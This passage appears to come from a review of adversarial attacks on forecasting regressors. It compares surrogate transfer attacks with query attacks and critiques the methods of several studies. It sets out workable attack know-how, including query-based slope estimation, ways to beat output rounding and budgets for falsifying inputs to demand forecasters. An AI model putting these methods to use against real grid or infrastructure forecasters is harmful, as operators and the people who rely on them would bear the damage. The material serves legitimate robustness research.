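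| TimesNet | 3.7% | 3.6% | 13.8% (white-box) | 4.3% |
| iTransformer | 6.8% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 8.1% (white-box) |

The transfer ratios range from 11%, for perturbations computed on iTransformer and applied to TimesNet, to 131%, for perturbations computed on SegRNN and applied to iTransformer. Perturbations from both FreTS and SegRNN harmed iTransformer more than those computed on iTransformer itself, so the white-box search again missed more harmful perturbations.

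The model whose error rose most under its own white-box attack was the worst surrogate here. The attack raised TimesNet's error by 13.8%, but TimesNet's perturbations raised the other models' errors by only about 4%. The gap was larger on a data set of electricity consumption, where the white-box attack raised iTransformer's error by 55.6% but iTransformer's perturbations raised TimesNet's by only 0.1%. In both cases, an attacker who judged perturbations by how much they raised the surrogate's error would have chosen badly.

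Adapted FGSM transferred less well than the accumulated attack. With SegRNN as the surrogate on ETTh1 and the same 10% budget, it raised the other three models' mean squared error by 5.7% on average, while the accumulated attack raised it by 8.9%. The following results are averages over all pairs of models.

| Data set | FGSM, surrogate attacks | Accumulated attack, surrogate attacks | Accumulated attack, white-box |
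|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (transformer measurements) | 4.3% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Electricity (consumption) | 4.4% | 8.0% | 25.7% |
| Traffic (road occupancy) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 9.5% |

Some perturbations improved the traffic forecasts. With TimesNet as the surrogate, for example, the accumulated attack lowered SegRNN's error by 2.7%. Su and colleagues also tested perturbations found by Bayesian optimisation, which uses no gradients. Changing the surrogate changed each target's error under these perturbations by no more than about 0.001, so they give a rough baseline for a perturbation that carries no useful information from the surrogate. They lowered SegRNN's traffic error by 3.8%. SegRNN apparently forecast traffic slightly better when its inputs were slightly wrong, so an attack had to cancel this improvement before it could raise the error. On ETTh1, the same baseline raised errors by at most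 1.6%, so the 5.7% increase from FGSM is weak but real transfer.

Su and colleagues then let the same reading have different false values in different forecasts, using the traffic data and a TimesNet surrogate. The increase in TimesNet's error under FGSM jumped from 3.8% to 85.9%. The effect on the other models barely changed: the increase went from 0.9% to 1.5% for FreTS and from 1.2% to 2.0% for iTransformer, while SegRNN's error still fell by about 3%. Separate perturbations for each forecast therefore make a white-box attack look far more dangerous than one an attacker could carry out, but they add almost nothing to transfer. The attack apparently used the extra freedom to exploit quirks of TimesNet that the other models don't share.

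This is also the only transfer test in which FGSM did not need random perturbations. The accumulated attack still did better, averaging 0.9% against 0.2% for FGSM, but both figures are very small, and TimesNet was the weakest surrogate on this data set. FGSM, BIM and the momentum attack gave identical results to two decimal places. This would happen if no slope changed sign between steps, because ten equal steps in the same direction reach the same point as one full step.

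Summing gradients from many windows probably helps transfer for the same reason that averaging several surrogates does. In plots for one randomly chosen sample, the accumulated perturbations from the four surrogates followed similar paths, while those from the momentum attack diverged.

Industrial soft sensors estimate quantities that are hard to measure directly, such as product quality, from readings that are easy to take. In *Adversarial Robustness Enhancement for Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) attack a soft sensor for silicon crystal growth. They reuse gradients from earlier steps to steady the attack's direction, so that the perturbation transfers better. Their method follows the knowledge-guided adversarial attack (KGAA) from *When Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors Encounter Reliability Challenges* (Guo, Liu and Liu, 2024). Guo, Chen and colleagues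 use both attacks to test an adversarially trained sensor.

### A surrogate that sees only one series

All the surrogates so far used the same input variables as their targets. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, tested one that did not. Their target was DeepVAR, a recurrent network that forecasts ten related series together. The attacker wanted to mislead the forecast of series 1 but could change only the history of one other series. Such indirect attacks can work with white-box access. On electricity data, changing one other series raised the forecast loss by 20%, and changing five raised it by 102%.

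For the transfer test, the researchers used DeepAR, which forecasts each series from its own past, as the surrogate. They used it to compute a perturbation of series 5 and fed the altered series into DeepVAR. They scored the forecasts with the weighted quantile loss, which measures errors in forecasts that give a range of likely values.

| Perturbation of series 5 | Loss on series 1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|
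| None | 0.288 | – |
| Computed on DeepAR | 0.322 | 0.034 |
| Computed on DeepVAR (white-box) | 0.390 | 0.102 |

The transfer ratio is a third, which is quite high given how little information the surrogate had. DeepAR has no input through which series 5 could affect series 1, so its gradient contains no information about that link. The attack on DeepAR was designed to distort the forecast of series 5, and any harm to series 1 was a side effect. The researchers nevertheless conclude that attacks on single-series models don't transfer effectively to multivariate ones.

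Any disturbance of series 5 may have caused some of that harm, and testing a random perturbation of the same size would have shown how much. The single-series attacker also knew to change series 5 because the white-box attack on DeepVAR had already identified it as the best target. An attacker with only DeepAR would have had to guess among nine series.

This case differs from guessing the wrong network type, because a CNN with the same input variables as a GRU can still learn most of the same slopes.

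### Comparing percentages across studies

The percentages in these results depend on how accurate each model was before the attack, so they don't support ranking engine-life models as the most vulnerable and current forecasters as the least.

*On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models* (Galib and Bashyal, 2023) tests white-box attacks on seven types of model. FGSM raised a GRU's RMSE from 0.02 to 0.28 on power consumption and from 0.19 to 0.39 on hurricane wind speeds. The absolute increases, 0.26 and 0.20, are fairly close, but the percentage increases are 1,300% and 105%. Rounding alone makes the first percentage almost meaningless. An unattacked RMSE printed as 0.02 could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, so the true increase could be anywhere from about 1,000% to 1,800%.

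The choice of test cases has a similar effect. Mode and Hoque tested their attacks on the 37 engines with at least 150 cycles of data, for which estimates are more accurate. The GRU's unattacked RMSE was 5.77 on these engines, compared with 7.62 in the earlier evaluation. An added error of about 25.7 cycles is a 446% increase over 5.77 but a 338% increase over 7.62.

The studies also use different error measures. Su and colleagues report a 5.7% rise in mean squared error, which is equivalent to a 2.8% rise in RMSE. The 18.7% rise in RMSE for the household LSTM is equivalent to a 41% rise in mean squared error.

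Budgets are also hard to match across studies. A budget of 0.2 on normalised data allows the same change to every reading, whereas a budget of 10% of each reading allows large changes to large readings and none to a reading of zero. Galib and Bashyal varied the budget between 0.1 and 0.3 depending on the model and the attack. They found FGSM stronger than BIM, the opposite of Mode and Hoque's result. On power consumption, BIM raised the GRU's error to only 0.09, a third of the error FGSM produced. The settings probably explain a gap that large, since BIM's small steps should usually do at least as well as FGSM's single large step with the same budget.

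Transfer ratios avoid the problem of the unattacked error, but they still depend on the error measure. In the engine study, the perturbation crafted on the LSTM did 50% as much damage to the GRU as the white-box attack when measured by RMSE, but only 33% as much when measured by mean squared error, because squaring gives more weight to the larger white-box errors.

Rankings within a single study are safer, since its attacks usually share data, measure and budget, but they may not hold in other studies. The CNN was the best surrogate in all three of Mode and Hoque's experiments, while the convolutional TimesNet was the worst on two of Su and colleagues' three data sets and second worst on the other. TimesNet is much more elaborate than a stack of three or four convolutional layers, so "convolutional" may be too broad a category for predicting which surrogate will transfer well.

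## What queries to the target add and what they cost

Most of the surrogates in these transfer experiments learned from records alone, so nothing corrected their slopes where the records held too little information. An attacker who can query the target can fill such gaps by measuring the target's slopes without a surrogate, or by using the target's answers to train or correct one.

Sometimes a single query is enough to correct the surrogate. Suppose again that the target computes x₁ + x₂, the surrogate computes 3x₁ − x₂, and the two inputs are equal in every record. The attacker raises x₁ by 0.1 and lowers x₂ by 0.1 in one record, then sends the result to the target. The surrogate predicts a rise of 0.4, but the target's output doesn't change. The only linear model that fits both the records and this answer is x₁ + x₂, so retraining a linear surrogate on them recovers the target exactly.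 Real networks have more inputs and are not linear, so recovering them takes many more queries.

### Measuring the target's slopes

In the Swiss study, the query attacker measured each slope by raising and lowering one input at a time. The formula is:

```
slope for input i  ≈  ( f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i) ) / 2h
```

Here f is the target, h is the size of the probe, and e_i is a list with 1 for input i and 0 for all the others. Measuring the slopes takes two queries for each input the attacker can change. The slopes shift as the attack moves the input, so the attacker measures them again at every step. With 24 hourly temperatures and 20 steps, attacking one day's forecast takes 2 × 24 × 20 = 960 queries. A new attack every day for a year would take about 350,000.

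The attacker can nearly halve the number of queries by comparing each raised input with the unchanged input instead of a lowered one. This one-sided method takes 25 queries per step, or 500 in total, but is less accurate where the target curves. For the function x² at x = 3, where the true slope is 6, a probe of 0.1 gives 6.1 with the one-sided method and exactly 6 with the two-sided method.

*Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which concerns classifiers, points out that one step of an attack may use several queries, so the number of steps a study reports can be lower than the number of queries. The difference is greatest for models with many inputs, because measuring every slope once takes two queries per input. One of the image classifiers that Lord and colleagues attacked has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 input values and would need more than half a million queries. The forecaster with 24 changeable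 temperatures needs 48.

An attacker can also probe random directions, changing all the inputs at once:

```
choose k random directions u_1 … u_k, each of length 1
and all perpendicular to each other

gradient estimate = Σ_j  u_j · ( f(x + h·u_j) − f(x − h·u_j) ) / 2h
```

Estimating the target's gradient along k directions takes 2k queries per step. For a small probe, the estimate is the part of the gradient that lies along those directions, and its typical alignment with the full gradient is √(k/d) for d inputs. With 6 directions and 24 inputs, a step takes 12 queries instead of the 48 needed for the full gradient, and the alignment is about 0.5. Twenty steps take 240 queries.

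The errors partly cancel if the attacker draws new directions at each step. On a linear target, with each step proportional to its estimate, the total perturbation after 20 steps would have an alignment of about 0.94. But a linear target's gradient never changes, so the attacker could have used 48 queries to measure it exactly and then reused it at every step. Random directions are therefore worthwhile only if the gradient changes so quickly that several rough steps achieve more than a single accurate step does.

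### Numerical outputs and class labels

Almost any probe changes a regressor's output, so each pair of queries gives the attacker a slope. A classifier that returns only a label will usually give the same label for both queries, so the attacker first has to find an input at which the label changes. Some classifiers also return a score for each class. According to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), attacks that use scores are generally stronger than attacks that use only labels. An operator can hide a classifier's scores and still provide a useful service, but can't do the same with a regressor, because the number it returns is the service.

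A label from a two-class classifier carries at most one bit of information. A demand forecast between 6,500 and 9,500 MW, given to the nearest megawatt, can take 3,001 values, so it carries up to 11.6 bits.

With exact outputs, an attacker can recover a linear model completely. A linear model with d inputs has d weights and a constant, so d + 1 outputs determine it, provided that the queries vary the inputs independently. Take the first toy forecaster on its hot day, with a morning temperature of 20°C, an afternoon temperature of 28°C and demand of 1,000 MW:

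| Query | Forecast (MW) | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 1,046 | |
| Morning temperature + 1°C | 1,050 | Slope of 4 |
| Afternoon temperature + 1°C | 1,058 | Slope of 12 |
| Today's demand + 10 MW | 1,051 | Slope of 0.5 |

The constant is then 1,046 − 4 × 20 − 12 × 28 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 130. The formula from these four queries holds only while the forecaster's air-conditioning unit is on and its heating unit is off. For a winter day, the attacker would need four more queries.

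### Rounded outputs

An operator can make slopes harder to measure by rounding the output. Rounding to the nearest multiple of q moves each output by at most q/2, so the difference between two outputs can be wrong by up to q. The slope can therefore be wrong by up to q/(2h). The table shows the toy forecaster's afternoon slope, which is really 12 MW per degree, when the operator rounds forecasts to 10 MW:

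| Probe size h | Rounded forecasts (MW) | Estimated slope | Largest possible error from rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1°C | 1,040 and 1,050 | 50 | 50 |
| 1°C | 1,030 and 1,060 | 15 | 5 |
| 5°C | 990 and 1,110 | 12 | 1 |

Larger probes reduce the rounding error, but they measure an average slope over a wider range. With a probe of 12°C, the lower query switches off the air-conditioning unit and the estimate drops to 10.

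Rounding hides the size of a slope more than its direction. It never reverses the order of two outputs, so if the rounded outputs differ, the attacker knows which true output is larger. An attacker with an L-infinity budget needs only the sign of each slope, so a slope estimate of 50 is as useful as one of 12. The attacker can't get the sign only when both outputs round to the same value, as happens when the morning temperature is probed by 0.1°C and the forecasts of 1,045.6 and 1,046.4 MW both become 1,050.

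The attacker can also measure the slope precisely by finding the two afternoon temperatures at which the rounded forecast jumps. The rounded forecast changes from 1,040 to 1,050 MW when the unrounded forecast passes 1,045 MW, and from 1,050 to 1,060 MW when it passes 1,055 MW. The attacker finds each jump by repeatedly halving the temperature interval that contains it. The jumps are 0.833°C apart, so the slope is 10 / 0.833 = 12 MW per °C. Locating both to within 0.001°C takes a little over 20 queries in total, compared with two queries for an exact output.

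Rounding offers even less protection against a surrogate trained on many queries, because the errors average out. Suppose the attacker queries 100 afternoon temperatures with a standard deviation of 3°C and fits a straight line. If the rounding errors behave like independent noise, the standard error of the slope is only about 0.1 MW per degree.

Rounding the target's output has no effect on a surrogate trained only on historical outcomes, because the historical records contain demand measured by meters and the attacker never uses that output.

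### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

The best-known experiments with queried surrogates are on classifiers. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) trained handwritten-digit classifiers on services run by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, then attacked the classifiers using only the labels the services returned.

They started with 100 or 150 images, obtained labels for them from the target and trained a surrogate. Then they shifted each image in the direction given by the signs of the surrogate's slopes, queried the target with the shifted images and retrained the surrogate on the enlarged set. Each round doubled the number of images. The query that corrected the linear surrogate earlier also tests the target in the direction that the surrogate would use for an attack. Surrogates trained on queries chosen with random noise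 failed to learn.

| Target | Surrogate | Queries | Altered images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | Neural network | 9,600 (calculated) | 84.24% |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% |
| Google | Logistic regression | 800 | 88.94% |

Papernot and colleagues don't give a query count for the MetaMind result, but their formula doubles the number of starting images each round, which gives 150 × 2⁶ = 9,600 queries. The attacks changed pixels by up to 30% of their range, and the targets misclassified only 5% to 8% of unaltered digits.

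The MetaMind surrogate classified only 81% of digits correctly, compared with 95% for the target, but it still produced effective attacks. Amazon's model was a logistic regression, like the surrogate used against it, which probably helped that attack. If the number of images doubles each round, ten rounds starting from 100 images would take 102,400 queries. Shifting only 400 randomly chosen images in each round after the third reduced this to 3,600. A version of this method with 2,000 queries raised the misclassification rate on Google's model to 97.72%.

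An attacker with a fixed number of queries has to decide how many to use for training the surrogate. *AMEBA* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Lucchese, 2021) presents an algorithm that makes this decision during the attack, again on classifiers. The algorithm used 100 of its 1,000 queries to train an initial surrogate. It used each remaining query either to label another training record or to try an attack, favouring whichever had succeeded more often so far. A training query counted as a success if it improved the surrogate's accuracy on the target's labels.

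Against a spam filter made of many decision trees, this produced 395 successful attacks. The best fixed split between training and attack produced 245, and the attacker could not have known in advance which split was best. The advantage was much smaller on a wine data set, with 241 successful attacks compared with 230. The fixed splits often had a higher success rate per attempt but left fewer queries for attempts.

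This trade-off exists because every attempted attack uses up a query. But an attacker who queries a forecaster through a public website and attacks it through a falsified weather feed could use the whole query budget on the surrogate. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) develops black-box attacks for cases in which some queries count more heavily against the budget than others, as they might if a valuation service manually checked unusually high valuations.

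In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) trained surrogates on the class probabilities returned by three target models, which classified network traffic as harmless or malicious. Two of the targets, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, are pretrained models that classify table rows using labelled examples supplied with the rows. The third, XGBoost, is a conventional model built from decision trees. The surrogates agreed with the targets on 98% to 99% of unaltered rows.

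Nassiri and colleagues compared each attack with random noise of the same maximum size. The largest difference was for TabPFN-2.5 on traffic from internet-connected devices, where the share of rows whose predicted class changed was 54 percentage points higher with the attack than with noise. For TabICL on another data set, the difference was 35 points with the smallest perturbation budget but less than 1 point with the largest, because noise then changed the predicted class almost as often.

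High agreement between the surrogates and the targets on unaltered rows therefore didn't guarantee a useful attack, even though the surrogates had learned from the targets' probabilities. Nassiri and colleagues don't report how many queries the surrogates needed. They also let the attack change every column, without checking whether the altered rows could be real network traffic.

### Using a surrogate to save queries

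An attacker can also use queries to test steps computed from a surrogate, instead of using them to train it, as in the attack by Lord and colleagues on image classifiers. If a step along the surrogate's gradient doesn't help, the attack tries the opposite step, which works when the surrogate's slope has the wrong sign. With one surrogate, the median number of queries was 6, 4 and 18 for three targets, and between 98.6% and 99.9% of attacks succeeded. With four surrogates, the median for the hardest target fell from 18 to 9.

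These counts are so low partly because an attack on a classifier can stop as soon as the class changes. A test on a regressor should instead report how far the attack shifts the prediction after different numbers of queries.

The method's fallback also depends on having many outputs. When no surrogate gradient helps, the attack tries a random mixture of the gradients for the surrogate's 1,000 class scores. A regressor with a single output has only one gradient, so every mixture points along the same line, and the attacker would have to use another surrogate or try random directions. A forecasting model that predicts 24 hourly values at once would have up to 24 gradients to mix.

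With two queries to a target regressor, one forwards and one backwards along the surrogate's gradient, an attacker could estimate how steeply the target responds in that direction. They could then discard the direction if the response is weak. They still wouldn't know how much more a white-box attack could achieve, because that depends on the target's full gradient.

The surrogate in *GRAPE* (2026) learns entirely from queries how the target's scores respond to different perturbations of a single image. The tests on image classifiers set upper limits of 2,000 or 4,000 queries per attack, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the medians that Lord and colleagues report.

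### Query and transfer attacks on tabular models

In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) compared transfer attacks with query attacks on classifiers built from decision trees. The transfer attacks used neural-network surrogates, trained on a separate set of labelled records the same size as each target's, and sent only the final altered row to the target. The two query attacks, boundary and HopSkipJump, started from a row that the target already put in the wrong class and moved it closer to the original, using only the target's predicted class.

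The table shows the average number of queries and the success rate. The ranges cover four target models and, for transfer, five ways of choosing which columns to change.

| Data | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump attack | Transfer attacks (one query) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Twitter users | 275–310 queries, 100% | About 120,000 queries, 100% | 3–86% |
| Deaths in intensive care | 902–3,532 queries, 99–100% | 119,000–122,000 queries, 98–99% | 8–49% |
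| Video quality | 57,600–60,200 queries, 66–83% | 16,300–118,400 queries, 50–68% | About 50% |

The boundary attack needed few queries on the Twitter data, but the query attacks changed about 103 columns there, compared with about 7 for the transfer attacks. Query counts are therefore hard to interpret without the size of the change. The transfer attacks on the same data did worst when they chose columns at random, succeeding less than 14% of the time. They succeeded more often when they changed the columns that mattered most to tree models trained to guide that choice.

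Itzhakev and colleagues estimate that producing an altered row took 518 seconds with queries and 244 seconds with transfer. Training models took about 240 of the 244 seconds, and the attacker has to do it only once. Each further transfer attack would take about 3 seconds.

These results don't show how many queries an attack on a regressor would need, because the boundary and HopSkipJump attacks used only class labels. A regressor's numerical output lets the attacker measure slopes from the start.

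### Query attacks on forecasters

In the Swiss study, measuring slopes with queries did more damage than using a surrogate. The nVITA attack on forecasters also uses queries, but it doesn't measure slopes. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Learn from Adversarial Examples* as a search for a few values to change in the input series. Each candidate specifies a time, a variable and the size of the change. The search combines and alters candidates, queries the target with the results, and keeps those that cause larger errors.

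To avoid repeating this search for every forecast, Xiao and colleagues ran nVITA on 100 input windows, changing one value in each, and trained a small neural network on the results. For a new window, this network predicts which value to change and by how much, without querying the target.

The table shows the results on German electricity consumption, with changes of up to 20% of the typical range of the data. The error measure is 0 for a perfect forecast and 1 for a model that always predicts the average.

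| Network | No attack | Generator | nVITA | Generator's share of nVITA's extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.591 | 0.705 | 0.917 | 35% |
| GRU | 0.541 | 0.620 | 0.883 | 23% |
| LSTM | 0.557 | 0.659 | 0.790 | 44% |

The generator caused less than half as much extra error as nVITA here, although Xiao and colleagues call their performance comparable. Enlarging the generator's perturbations by a factor of 1.75 raised its extra error to between 67% and 130% of nVITA's. On oil-fund prices, neither attack had much effect.

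On New Zealand temperatures with a 5% budget, the generator damaged both recurrent networks' predictions more than nVITA did. The generator's formula has no clipping step, so its changes may have exceeded the budget. The study also lacks a random-noise baseline to show whether the generator learned anything more specific than disturbing one value.

Xiao and colleagues also applied changes learned on one network to the others. They conclude that changes learned on the CNN work less well on the recurrent networks than on the CNN. But they compare total errors, and the CNN was the least accurate network before any attack, so the difference may not reflect poor transfer.

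The generator saves queries only if the attacker uses it often enough. Xiao and colleagues don't report query counts, but they run nVITA with a population of 15 for at most 60 rounds. If that means 15 queries per round, each window takes up to 900 queries, and the 100 windows used to train the generator take up to 90,000. Attacking all 250 windows in the experiment with nVITA would take up to 225,000. An attacker who wants to falsify fewer than 100 forecasts would use fewer queries by running nVITA on each one, and would do more damage on the electricity data.

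A brief search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that measured query budgets for regressors. The figure of 960 queries for 24 temperatures and 20 steps is therefore a calculation. The actual number might be lower if an attacker needs fewer steps or a good surrogate replaces most of the probes.

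## How far laboratory results apply to systems in use

An attacker who can't query a forecaster in daily use has to rely on records that probably differ from the operator's training data. Most experiments avoid this problem. In the Swiss demand study, the surrogates learned from the target's own records, and later work still does this. *GENADA* (2026), which attacks time-series classifiers, recommends training the surrogate on the target's training set, ideally with a similar architecture and settings. *Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning* (2022), which attacks regressors that set transmission power in mobile networks, uses the same data set for the surrogate and the target. In the black-box version of the traffic attack by Liu and colleagues, the surrogate learns from the training data or from queries.

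### Surrogates trained on other records

A search found no study that trained a regressor's surrogate on fewer records, or on records from another period or site, and measured how well attacks still transferred. The closest result is on missing inputs, from the earlier test on electricity data. Attacks made with a surrogate that received only one of ten related series had a third of the effect of white-box attacks. The other evidence comes from image classifiers.

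In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) varied the share of training images common to the surrogate and target models, from none to all. Both models had the same architecture and number of training images. On two collections with many classes, attacks worked better when the models shared more images, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.82. The correlation was only 0.32 on pictures of clothing, and −0.43 on a collection of small colour images, where attacks tended to work better with less sharing. The researchers could not explain this.

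The two models were trained on separate sets of images from the same collection. The equivalent for a demand forecaster would be to give the operator the even days of a three-year record and the attacker the odd days. An attacker with records from another decade or region would have data that differs more from the operator's.

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) wanted to test commercial services but did not know what data to train a surrogate on. For their study, *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, they collected images for three two-class tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, once through Bing and once through Google, and trained 72 classifiers with three architectures and four class balances. Attacks did best when surrogate and target had the same architecture, even if their images came from different search engines. When the architectures differed, most attacks had little success.

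Alecci and colleagues also conclude that the source of the training images affects how well attacks transfer. But they compared Bing-trained surrogates attacking Google-trained targets with the reverse. The surrogate and target had different sources in both cases, so the comparison can't show how much transfer drops when an attacker lacks images from the target's source.

A mismatch in class balance also weakened the attacks. Regressors have no classes, but their training data can still cover some conditions better than others. A surrogate trained on a few mild summers has hardly any data for days above 30°C, so its slopes at those temperatures are very unreliable, even if its forecasts are accurate on average.

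### Retraining, drift, preprocessing and fixed inputs

A target can change after the attacker has trained the surrogate. For example, suppose the target computes 3x₁ − x₂, and the two inputs are equal in every record. A surrogate that matches it exactly gives the perturbation (+ε, −ε), which raises the output by 4ε. If the operator retrains from new random weights, the target might become x₁ + x₂, which this perturbation doesn't move, or −x₁ + 3x₂, which it lowers by 4ε. All three versions fit the records equally well. Raising both inputs by ε would raise the output of each version by 2ε, so retraining from new weights most weakens attacks that rely on behavior specific to one training run. If the operator instead continues training from the old weights on similar records, the target's response to the original perturbation stays the same and the attack still works.

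Drift is a change in the real relationship between inputs and outcomes. Suppose demand was once lowest at 22°C, but the spread of air conditioning has moved that minimum to 18°C. On a 20°C day, a surrogate trained on old records has a negative temperature slope, while an up-to-date target has a positive one, so an attack meant to raise the forecast would lower it. On a 30°C day, both slopes are positive and the attack works. It may do more damage than the surrogate predicts if demand has become more sensitive to heat. Drift also does not stop the attack from transferring when the operator's model is as outdated as the attacker's.

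Preprocessing is any change the operator makes to the inputs before the model uses them. A change of units doesn't hinder an attacker who works in the original units, but smoothing can weaken the attack. If the operator replaces each hourly temperature with the average of that reading and its two neighbours, a perturbation of +1°C in every hour passes through unchanged, but one that alternates between +1°C and −1°C shrinks to a third of its size and changes sign in every hour except perhaps the first and last.

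An attacker can add a guess at the preprocessing to the surrogate. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, 2026) did this for image classifiers protected by a step that cleans the image first. Perturbations of at most 4/255 per pixel, computed through one cleaning method, succeeded against others 80.4% of the time on average. However, the same classifier followed every cleaning step, so the attacker lacked only the details of the preprocessing.

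An attack does less damage when the attacker can't change every input. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation in a Massive MIMO Network* (Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson, 2021) attacks a regressor that takes the positions of 20 phones, given as 40 coordinates, and lets the attacker alter all of them. If the output were about equally sensitive to each coordinate, an attacker who controlled one phone would achieve about a twentieth of the effect. The attacker may also have to keep each change small to avoid detection. *Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning* keeps the changes within normal GPS error, because the base station might notice larger ones by estimating the phones' positions independently.

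Such restrictions also weaken white-box attacks, as does Su and colleagues' rule that each past reading can have only one false value. The transfer ratio can therefore stay high even as the damage becomes trivial.

### An attack designed for live data

In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues try to make forecasting attacks more realistic. They argue that access to the full history is often unrealistic, so their system keeps only a recent window of readings. The attacker perturbs fewer than 10% of time steps, and they report that this increases prediction error by up to 2.42 times.

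The attack is white-box, so this figure doesn't measure transfer from a surrogate. The attack uses the target's gradients to choose the perturbation and the target's prediction intervals (ranges meant to contain the outcome with a set probability) to choose when to attack. An attacker with a surrogate would need its gradients and prediction intervals to resemble the target's. The forecaster also trains only once, on the first window, so the experiment doesn't test retraining.

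Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe their strategy as attacking when the model is most confident, but the rule as printed selects the steps at which it is least certain. They attack when the width of the forecast's interval reaches or exceeds a threshold based on recent widths. A forecast of 1,046 MW is less certain with an interval from 946 to 1,146 MW than with one from 1,036 to 1,056 MW. They call the width a measure of uncertainty and explain that intervals widen in volatile periods, yet they also write that wider intervals indicate higher confidence.

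The figure of 2.42 compares the RMSE under the selective attack with the RMSE under an attack that ignores the intervals, and each RMSE covers only the attacked steps. Steps with wide intervals tend to have large errors even without an attack, so the selective attack could have a higher RMSE even if its perturbations had no effect. The results do not include the error at the selected steps without an attack, or the effect of random noise at those steps.

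The effect of the budget adds to this doubt. The table shows the results for BIM on household electricity data from Texas, the case with the largest ratio. The ratios differ slightly from the published one because of rounding.

| Budget | RMSE, selective attack | RMSE, non-selective attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.241 | 0.100 | 2.41 |
| 0.10 | 0.268 | 0.140 | 1.91 |
| 0.15 | 0.289 | 0.177 | 1.63 |

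Extending these figures in a straight line to a budget of zero gives an RMSE of about 0.22 for the selected steps and 0.06 for the others. If this estimate is right, the whole gap between the two attacks existed before anyone changed an input. The estimate is rough because the errors may not follow a straight line below a budget of 0.05. Measuring the unattacked error at the selected steps would show whether it is correct.

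Scoring only the attacked steps also does not show how little the rest of the series changes. If an attack raised the RMSE from 0.10 to 0.24 on a tenth of the steps, the RMSE over the whole series would rise only to 0.12. A tester should report both figures, because a few large errors at peak demand can matter more than the average.

### What random noise would have done

Any disturbance of the inputs can add error, so a test of transfer needs a comparison with random noise of the same size. Suppose a forecaster uses temperatures from three weather stations, and its forecast rises by 4 MW for each degree of warming at any one station. The forecast is exactly right before the attack, and the attacker may change each temperature by 1°C. If the surrogate has the correct sign for all three slopes, the attacker raises all three temperatures and the error becomes 12 MW.

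Now let a coin toss decide whether each temperature rises or falls by 1°C. There are eight equally likely combinations:

| Random changes | Combinations | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| All three in the same direction | 2 | 12 MW |
| Two in one direction, one in the other | 6 | 4 MW |

The average error is (2 × 12 + 6 × 4) / 8 = 6 MW. Noise alone therefore causes 6 of the 12 MW, and the surrogate adds the other 6 MW.

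For a directional attack, however, the random changes raise the forecast as often as they lower it, so their average signed shift is zero. The full 12 MW shift is therefore due to the surrogate.

If the surrogate has one of the three signs wrong, the attack shifts the forecast by only 4 MW, and random noise does more damage on average. In the mobile-network study, Manoj and colleagues counted how often the predicted power for a cell exceeded the permitted total. White-box attacks caused this in up to 86% of cases, but in at least one black-box comparison, random perturbations caused it more often than transferred ones. *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO* (2022) also found transferred attacks generally less potent than attacks computed with the target's own gradients.

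For classifiers, Alecci and colleagues compared seven standard attacks with six simple image changes, such as blurring, Gaussian noise and a black square. The simple changes did better in 79, 81 and 101 of 336 comparisons on the three tasks, mostly where surrogate and target had different architectures. The researchers matched the changes by a minimum similarity to the original image instead of by the size of the perturbation, so these are not strict noise baselines. Still, an attacker who guesses the wrong architecture may gain little from computing gradients.

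The Swiss demand study and those by Mode and Hoque did not include a random-noise baseline, so their results do not separate the effect of using the surrogate's gradients from the effect of perturbing the inputs at all.

### Stricter tests and the choice of surrogates

Wang and colleagues propose stricter tests of transfer for image classifiers. They use a smaller budget, require the target to output a particular wrong class, and include only images that every model classifies correctly before the attack. They also test transfer between ordinary and adversarially trained models with the same architecture.

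With a budget of 16/255 per pixel, the best of seven attacks made on an ordinary surrogate, the convolutional network ResNet-50, fooled three other ordinary classifiers 71.9% of the time on average. At 4/255, its success rate fell to 14.3%, although it still fooled the surrogate itself on 96.4% of images. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong class, it succeeded 11.7% of the time at 16/255 and 0.3% of the time at 4/255. The choice of surrogate also mattered. When Wang and colleagues made the same attack on another ordinary network, ConvNeXt-B, its average success rate at 16/255 was 95.5%.

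Wang and colleagues argue that large budgets overstate transfer because they can damage the image enough to confuse any model. But a smaller budget also weakens perturbations that exploit slopes the models share, so the fall from 71.9% to 14.3% could reflect either effect or both. Ordinary PGD perturbations made on the same ResNet-50 with the larger budget fooled the other models only 6.2% of the time, which suggests that a change of that size isn't enough by itself to confuse them. Testing random noise with the same budget would check this more directly.

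These rules need some changes for regressors. A tester can limit perturbations to sizes that would pass the operator's data checks, and score the prediction's shift in the intended direction, so that a shift the wrong way counts against the attack. Instead of selecting correctly classified images, the tester can subtract the model's error without the attack from its error under attack at the same time steps. This subtraction would have removed the main ambiguity in *INTARG*.

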